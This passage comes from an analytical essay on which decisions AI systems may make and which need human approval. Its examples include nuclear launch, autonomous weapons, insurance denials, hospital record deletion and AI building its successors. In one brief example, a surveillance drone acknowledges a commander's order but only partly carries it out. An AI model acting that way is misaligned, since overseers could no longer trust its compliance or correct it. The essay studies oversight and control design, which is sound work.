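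But having a human decide doesn't guarantee that the people affected will be heard. Nobody had a chance to argue with the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches. An AI could listen to the daughter for three hours at night, answer every question and revise its recommendation when she mentions something new. Amodei made a similar point about customer service, where human staff lose patience and conversations are often robotic anyway. If the decision must be open to change when someone gives good reasons, a well-designed AI might do better than many hospitals.

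Whether anything would still be missing depends partly on whether an AI understands the daughter or only produces the replies an understanding person would give. Philosophers disagree about that, and a hospital cannot wait for them to settle it. The argument is easier to defend as a claim about what people are entitled to ask for. A patient who trusts an AI more than a human should be free to choose it, because it would be odd to force a human decision-maker on her out of respect for her. But a stranger whose water an AI agent plans to cut off has not chosen to let an AI decide, and she can fairly complain if she cannot reach anyone who could stop it.

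### One mistake made everywhere

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a patient with the same rare condition. If each hospital's doctors decide independently and are wrong 5 percent of the time, about five patients will suffer a mistake. If all 100 hospitals use one AI that has a 2 percent chance of misjudging the condition, there will usually be no mistakes, but there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 patients will suffer one. The AI still makes fewer mistakes on average, two compared with the doctors' five.

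For separate patients, many people would accept that gamble, since a hundred deaths in one week are no worse in total than a hundred spread over years. It looks different when mistakes make each other worse. An electricity grid can cover for a few districts that have been wrongly disconnected, but not for all of them together. If harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous mistakes, the expected harm is

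Doctors' independent errors: 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 5² = 29.75

One shared AI: 0.02 × 100² = 200

The AI makes less than half as many mistakes on average but does nearly seven times the harm. The square is only an illustration, and the actual relationship would depend on the grid.

Mistakes are also easier to discover when many doctors decide separately. If some doctors keep treating patients with the rare condition and a few patients recover, other doctors can learn from it. If one AI advises withdrawing life support in every such case and every hospital complies, nobody will find out whether any of those patients could have recovered.

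Having many people involved also means that some may refuse. In the interview, Amodei worried that constitutional protections depend on soldiers who would disobey an illegal order, and that fully autonomous weapons might remove this protection. The doctor who walked away from the organ donation in Kentucky refused in a similar way. Replacing her with a more accurate system might reduce ordinary mistakes but also remove the last person who could refuse to take part in a terrible one.

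Defenders of AI can fairly reply that human errors are correlated too, because doctors share textbooks and prejudices, and a prejudice can persist in a profession for decades. Once engineers find a fault in an AI, they can correct every copy overnight. Hospitals could also limit the harm from shared errors without relying on human decision-makers, by using several different systems or introducing a new one gradually. Amodei himself sees a benefit in training many AIs slightly differently. However, models from different developers still share many of their errors, and a correction comes too late for anyone who has already died. The argument therefore justifies limits on how many irreversible decisions one system makes before anyone can see the results. It justifies requiring a human to make the decision only where human mistakes differ from the AI's, or where the ability to refuse an order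 matters.

### Authority without accuracy

End-of-life law suggests that the right to decide does not depend on accuracy alone. American law lets relatives decide even though they mispredict patients' wishes nearly a third of the time. No state lets a stranger replace a patient's daughter just because the stranger can use a good survey to predict the patient's wishes more accurately.

Many patients seem to agree. In a 2000 study by Christina Puchalski and colleagues, 71 percent of 513 very old hospital patients and 78 percent of 646 seriously ill patients said that if they lost capacity, they would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. The researchers did not offer them a computer program as an alternative, and some patients may have expected their relatives to know more when the time came. But their answers are hard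 to explain if they cared only about getting the treatment they had predicted they would want.

A critic could say that this shows a fault in the law. Legislatures gave the decision to relatives when nobody had a better way to find out what patients wanted, and families have held other powers over each other that few people now defend. If software could cut wrong predictions from 32 percent to 10, then under the old rule 22 more patients in every hundred would receive treatment they would have refused, or lose treatment they would have accepted. A patient might reasonably object to a higher risk of error so that her son can feel involved.

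The critic is partly right, because accuracy already matters in law. That is why surrogates are asked for evidence and why judges can remove a guardian with a conflict of interest. English law gives relatives no automatic power to decide. A surrogate who refused even to look at a good prediction would be hard to defend.

But the reply fails for patients who can speak for themselves. A competent adult may refuse a ventilator for reasons her doctors think foolish, and they may be right that she would later have been glad of it. Judges uphold her refusal anyway, because it is her body. If greater accuracy gave anyone the right to decide, her doctors would have had that right long before AI did. A surrogate's authority derives from the patient's, either because she appointed the surrogate or because the law provides for one when she appointed no one, and predicting more accurately does not confer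 that authority.

The same is true outside medicine. An agent may know better than Daniel which of his theatre's recordings people will want in 2040, so he has reason to listen to it, but the decision is still his because the recordings are his. Who decides hardly matters for a car's automatic brakes, because the driver and the child in the road both want the car to stop and there is no time to ask them.

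Amodei's principle that legitimacy should come before efficiency has the same basis. An AI that forecasts the effects of a tax better than any economist has no more right to impose it than the economist does. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, turns the principle against him, arguing that a legitimate process would first ask the public whether to build machines that replace human labour, and that no AI company has done so. He quotes Amodei saying in February that he would not yet give legislatures a say in the document that sets out Claude's values, because legislatures are so slow. One reply to Lovely is that most inventors have never asked the public's permission, and a government can still regulate what they build. That reply is weaker for a technology that its makers think might escape human control, since a vote held afterwards could come too late.

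## Sorting decisions by how much human involvement they need

If accuracy alone does not give anyone the right to decide, people still have to work out which decisions to keep and which to delegate. The law on withdrawing life support is a good guide only for decisions that resemble a withdrawal.

### Where the medical comparison holds

Most decisions to withdraw treatment have five features.

- They are permanent, because the patient will probably die.
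- They depend on values, because the right answer depends partly on what the patient would accept.
- They mainly affect one identifiable person.
- They leave time to deliberate, usually days or weeks.
- They are few enough for a hospital to spend hours on each.

The medical safeguards rely on these features. People can review a reversible action afterwards and correct most mistakes. When values hardly matter, as with a car's brakes, testing can largely settle whether a person or a machine should decide. When an action affects thousands of strangers, no surrogate can speak for them all, so somebody has to represent those at risk.

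Reviewers may have too little time because a decision is urgent or because there are too many decisions. Hiring more reviewers solves only the second problem. If an insurer makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes 10 minutes to review, it needs 250 reviewers working 400 minutes a day (10,000 × 10 / 400). With only five, each decision gets 12 seconds. But more reviewers would not give anyone longer to respond to an incoming missile. For decisions that urgent, people have to settle beforehand what the machine may do.

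Sometimes nobody can be hired to review an AI's decisions. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays without a radiologist. In an early test there, the software scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means it would score a patient with tuberculosis higher than one without it 84 percent of the time. Requiring a radiologist to approve every result could leave many people unscreened.

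The software's mistakes are harder to correct when it clears a sick person than when it flags a healthy one. The healthy person gets another test, while the sick person may go home untreated and infect others. A clinic that has a doctor for one hour a day should therefore have her check the X-rays that the software only just cleared. Brown and Yamoah object that nobody tells patients that software read their X-rays, and that patients have no formal way to ask a person to check the result. Telling them would take little effort, even where doctors are scarce.

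### Four classes of decision

Human involvement can take four forms, from the strictest to the loosest.

- Several people must approve. AI may advise, but the action goes ahead only if at least two people with different roles agree.
- One person must give an informed sign-off, and would pass the six checks on an approver.
- AI acts, but a person who understands the action gets a warning and can stop it in time.
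- AI acts, and people audit its actions later.

A designer can start sorting an action by asking whether people could repair the damage afterwards. If so, a later audit is usually enough. If not, someone should approve the action first when there is time to ask, and a second person should approve it too if the harm would be grave or would fall on people who have no say. If there is no time to ask, the AI should act only under a narrow plan that people approved earlier, and someone should be able to stop it if there is enough time to step in.

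The table applies this to eleven decisions. "Disputed" marks the placements that reasonable people reject.

| Decision | Permanent? | Depends on values? | One person affected? | Time to deliberate? | Few cases? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes | No, millions | Minutes, in a retaliation | Yes | Several approvals (disputed) |
| Attacking people | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Often | Not with AI targeting | One sign-off (disputed) |
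| Shooting down an incoming missile | Yes | Slightly | No | Seconds | Usually | A person can stop it |
| Withdrawing life support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several approvals |
| Denying insurance cover | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Hours or days | No | One sign-off |
| Imprisoning someone for years | Yes, the years are lost | Yes | Mainly | Yes | Fairly | Several approvals |
| Ending a parent's rights | Usually | Yes | No, a family | Yes | Yes | Several approvals |
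| Deleting the only copy of data | Yes | Sometimes | Often not | Usually | No | One sign-off, or more for strangers' data |
| Making a large payment | Once it settles | Slightly | Usually | Hours | No | One sign-off |
| Making a small payment within a set limit | Once it settles | Slightly | Usually | Hours | No | Later audit |
| Letting a much stronger AI help build its successor | Possibly | Yes | No, everyone | If companies allow it | Yes | Several approvals (disputed) |

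### Nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia had not. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons.

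Congress is now considering a stricter rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft leaves out a ban on AI helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards on military AI in the bill.

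A rule about the launch decision does not cover the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He could make that judgment because he knew something about the system's weaknesses. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how American early-warning systems process, verify and present information. But a president who sees only an AI's summary could not do what Petrov did. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might be to show commanders readings from two separate types of sensor and label anything an AI has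 inferred.

Few people want AI to launch nuclear weapons, but in 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs an automated system to guarantee retaliation because new missiles leave its president so little time to respond. They are right about the time pressure, but a false alarm in such a system could start the war it was meant to deter.

Requiring several approvals is more controversial, because it goes further than American practice. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, although other people have to verify the order and carry it out. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring Congress to authorise any first nuclear strike. Opponents fear that this would weaken deterrence. The case for more approvals is strongest for a first strike, since a country not under attack has time to get them.

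### Lethal force

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack while an operator supervises them.

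The Senate committee's draft would write this standard into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. But the committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would have to test them.

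No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for one by the end of 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States supported that resolution but opposed its successor in 2025. The main negotiations take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where a group of governments had until a review conference in November 2026 to complete its proposals. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a binding text.

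Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone or answer for it afterwards. Opponents reply that the existing laws of war already apply, that enemies would ignore new ones, and that a machine might hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. Requiring one informed human approval for each attack on people is reasonable because the attacker can often wait. Governments that accept control through planning would instead let the weapon choose among targets in a set area, as long as a person can stop it.

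Radio jamming makes this harder, because an operator can lose contact with a drone just before it strikes. If she approved an attack on a particular vehicle before losing contact, the drone could finish that attack without turning the decision over to AI. It should not be able to choose another vehicle if the first one disappears.

When there are too many decisions to review, people can end up approving them without proper checks, even if nobody is in a hurry. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern about American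 targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. An army should not ask its AI for more targets than its staff can properly check.

The power to stop a weapon also needs testing. In a hypothetical scenario from Sahoo, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo would divide the actual change in behaviour by the change ordered, which here gives 0.4. He would also send small, harmless corrections during a mission to check that agents still obey.

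### Treatment and insurance

Withdrawing life support has all five features, so the existing requirement that a surrogate and doctors agree, with a second opinion, should stay. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) would require human intervention whenever a medical agent's decision could have irreversible outcomes. The hospital would record who intervened, and an ethics committee would review agents' decisions as rigorously as it reviews doctors'.

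Bisson and colleagues imagine an AI agent treating a 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer, who wants aggressive treatment whatever his chances. Recommending only comfort care would override his wishes, but the drugs he wants may kill him. A better prediction of his survival would not settle which is worse. In a pandemic, when a hospital may take a ventilator from one patient to save another, even the patient's own wishes are not enough to decide. The community needs a rule that people have debated in advance, and doctors who can explain how they applied it.

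Insurance denials are far more common. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Software can still approve care. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, while Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for such a denial.

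Limiting the rule to denials makes it practical. KFF, a health research organisation, counted nearly 50 million requests for prior approval in 2023 to Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that covers many older Americans. The insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million. If a proper review takes 10 minutes and a doctor works 1,800 hours a year, reviewing every request would take about 4,600 doctors, but reviewing only the denials would take about 300. Patients or their doctors appealed roughly 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. The appealed denials were probably among the weakest, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower, but the results suggest that a careful reviewer would find many to correct.

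An insurer could object that software applies its criteria more consistently than tired doctors do, which is a good reason to let software check the doctors. But the insurer saves money when it denies care, and a patient with cancer may not survive a long appeal, so requiring one informed sign-off from a doctor seems right. None of these laws guarantees that, since a doctor could still sign in seconds. The laws may not last either. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, and whether rules like California's survive would depend on its final wording.

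### Prison and the removal of children

Even if a court releases a prisoner, it cannot give back the years already served. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence for Eric Loomis, although the sentencing judge had seen a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. The justices said that a score may inform a sentence but must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They also required written warnings about the program's limits. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

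Imprisoning someone for a long time or permanently ending a parent's rights should require several approvals. In practice, this means a judge who has heard both sides, and a right of appeal. Removing a child in an emergency is different because waiting may leave the child in danger. A social worker or police officer may have to decide immediately, with a court hearing within days.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives calls to a child-abuse hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff then decide whether to investigate, and a court decides whether to remove a child from the home. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that relying on the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and White children, compared with 9 when staff decided. The smaller gap shows that staff were not just copying the score, though it does not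 prove that their decisions were more accurate.

A decision to release a defendant needs fewer safeguards than a decision to detain one, at least from the defendant's point of view. Kentucky has let court staff use a points score to release some low-risk people charged with minor offences, without waiting for a judge. A wrongful release can still harm a victim, so this exception should stay limited to minor charges.

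### Deletions and payments by agents

No general law requires a person to approve an AI agent's deletion of ordinary company data. A company can audit deletions afterward instead of approving each one first if it has tested a separate copy and nobody needs the data in the meantime. If the agent would be deleting the only copy, a person should approve the deletion first.

Banks have more developed rules, some of which suit agents well. When a customer in the EU pays online, her bank must usually verify her identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. The resulting code is valid only for that amount and that recipient, so a criminal who changes either one cannot use it. Approvals given to an agent should work the same way, so that permission to pay a supplier €5,000 cannot be used to pay someone else.

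A bank may skip this check for online payments of up to €30 until the skipped payments total more than €100 or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses. This resembles Sahoo's irreversibility budget, but money is easier to measure than irreversibility. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to delay a payment by up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A company could set similar limits for its agents, auditing small payments later and requiring a person to approve large ones. For the largest payments, it could require a second person's approval, as many finance departments already do.

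### AI that builds its successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. This has not happened yet, but companies already use AI for much of the work. A model with an undetected fault could pass it on to a more capable successor that people can no longer correct. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a 29 November letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend.

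This decision affects everyone, so no surrogate can speak for those at risk. But as in medicine, there are few enough decisions to review each one carefully. A leading company trains only a few major models a year, so it could spend weeks on each.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

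- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both their release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
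- Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed giving the government power to prevent or discourage companies from releasing models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. The power to block training matters too, because some of the danger arises before release, when a company can use a model to help build its successor.

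Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now and may lengthen it. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Staff used the time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

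Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that the most dangerous stage is six generations of models away. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, and even waiting 90 days each time would add only about a year and a half.

The default at the end of the wait matters as much as its length. If a company may use the model on day 15 unless somebody objects, it can do so before the tests are finished. A safer rule would keep the restriction until named people confirm that they have completed the tests and accept the results. They should include someone outside the company who can refuse. Reviewers can still audit everyday work afterward, such as an agent fixing a bug in training code, because approving every such task in advance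 would overwhelm them.

People dispute this placement from both sides. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead an agreement that halts dangerous AI development while preserving access to current, safe uses. They think an approval process would allow something nobody yet knows how to do safely. Others think the proposals go too far or would not work against rivals. Parekh notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented from Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the latest version. But the Senate draft that Stan describes would also let the federal government block unsafe models, so the idea has some support in Congress.

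Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good. These aims fit an approval process, but they do not yet establish who could refuse a training run or on what evidence. Only an international agreement could fully address the worry that a company that waits will lose to a competitor that does not.

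### An agent asked to erase a hospital's archive

An English hospital pays £2,000 a month to store 200,000 old patient records. Its IT manager asks an AI agent to erase every record the hospital no longer has to keep. This will save money in the manager's budget, and the patients know nothing about it.

The agent begins by listing the records without deleting any. National guidance generally requires hospitals to keep an adult's records for eight years after the last treatment and a child's until the patient's 25th birthday, with longer periods for some conditions. The agent finds 15,000 records of patients who were treated as children and are still under 25, and 5,000 that the hospital must keep for lawsuits or other reasons. It proposes to delete the other 180,000. The hospital's backups of these records will expire within a month of the deletion, making it permanent.

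Old records can matter decades later. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which reported in 2024, heard from people who could not prove that a transfusion had infected them because their hospital records no longer existed. But keeping everything forever is not a neutral default, because data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and some patients would be glad to have old notes about an abortion or an addiction deleted.

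The hospital requires two approvals because the harm would fall on strangers. The records manager checks the retention rules, and the hospital's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for protecting patients' information, considers what patients would want. Either can refuse, and neither gains from the savings.

The records manager checks a random sample of 300 records and finds no mistakes. Up to about 1 percent of the whole list, or 1,800 records, could still be wrong, so she has separate software compare every date of birth and date of last treatment with the hospital's main patient register, which the agent cannot edit. The software finds 700 patients whose treatment continued at another clinic, and she removes them from the list.

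The two approvers then agree to hide the remaining 179,300 records for 90 days. A record that somebody needs once in twenty years will probably go unused during those 90 days, so the delay cannot be relied on to protect any single record. But if 1 percent of the records are requested each year, the hospital will receive about 440 requests in that period, enough to reveal a pattern. Sixty come from former patients of the same surgeon, several of whom have similar injuries. The Guardian decides to keep all 9,000 records of the surgeon's patients, and the hospital begins an investigation.

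The other 380 requests show that people still need 300 more records. The agent prepares a new list of 170,000 records, which leaves out these and the records of the surgeon's patients. Both approvers see the final list, and the deletion software will run only if the list still matches the one they approved. If either approver does not answer, the records stay hidden and the request goes to a named deputy. The software logs what it does and erases the records in batches so that the records manager can stop it if something looks wrong. The agent never has the password needed to delete records.

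### A defence system with 20 seconds to respond

A warship's radar detects an object that will hit the ship in 20 seconds. The ship's defence system must launch an interceptor at least 8 seconds before impact. Its sensors need 3 seconds to confirm the object's path, which leaves an officer 9 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and respond.

In nine seconds she can recognise a friendly aircraft she was expecting, but not identify an unknown object. If the system needed her approval to fire, a moment's confusion could kill the crew. The system should therefore fire unless she stops it, under a plan people approved before the ship sailed.

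In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the criteria for identifying a missile were too broad and that the operators had been trained to trust the system. So requiring a human decision, even with a minute to make it, gave little protection against badly written criteria.

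The ship's captain, a weapons engineer and a legal adviser write a narrower rule. The system may fire automatically only at objects flying just above the sea, heading for the ship and failing to identify themselves as friendly. It may do so only in an area closed to civilian aircraft and during hours the captain has set.

The planners use the threshold formula to decide how certain the system must be before it fires. Suppose that a missile hit would kill 40 sailors on average, and that the worst likely mistake with a low-flying object is shooting down a friendly jet with two people on board. Counting only deaths, the system should fire if the probability of a missile exceeds 2/42, or about 5 percent. If the object could be an airliner carrying 200 people, the threshold rises to 200/240, or about 83 percent. The planners therefore don't let the system fire automatically at anything flying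 high enough to be an airliner, and they accept that this leaves the ship more exposed to some attacks.

On the day, the system confirms a low, fast object and sounds the alarm with 17 seconds left. The officer's screen shows the object's height, its course and the nearest known friendly aircraft, and she has a button that cancels the launch against that object alone. If her only button switched off the whole system, she would have to expose the ship to every other missile to spare one jet. She sees no reason to stop the launch, and the system fires with 8 seconds left.

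If the object had been 11 seconds away, she would have had no time to intervene, and the captain's plan would have been the only human control. That can be acceptable for a system that shoots down missiles in a closed area, but it would not be for one that chooses its own targets in a city, because the person approving the plan could not have judged those attacks in advance.

The system may also calculate where the missile came from, but it must not strike the launcher without a commander's informed approval. The launcher may be beside a school, and the 20-second limit applies only to defending the ship, so people can still decide whether to strike the launcher after the missile is gone.

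Within 72 hours of the attack, someone who did not write the plan examines the sensor data and the officer's actions. If the object was a friendly jet, the reviewer should ask whether anyone could have recognised it from that screen in 9 seconds. If not, the people who wrote and approved the plan should answer for the deaths, and the captain should switch off automatic fire until they have corrected the plan.
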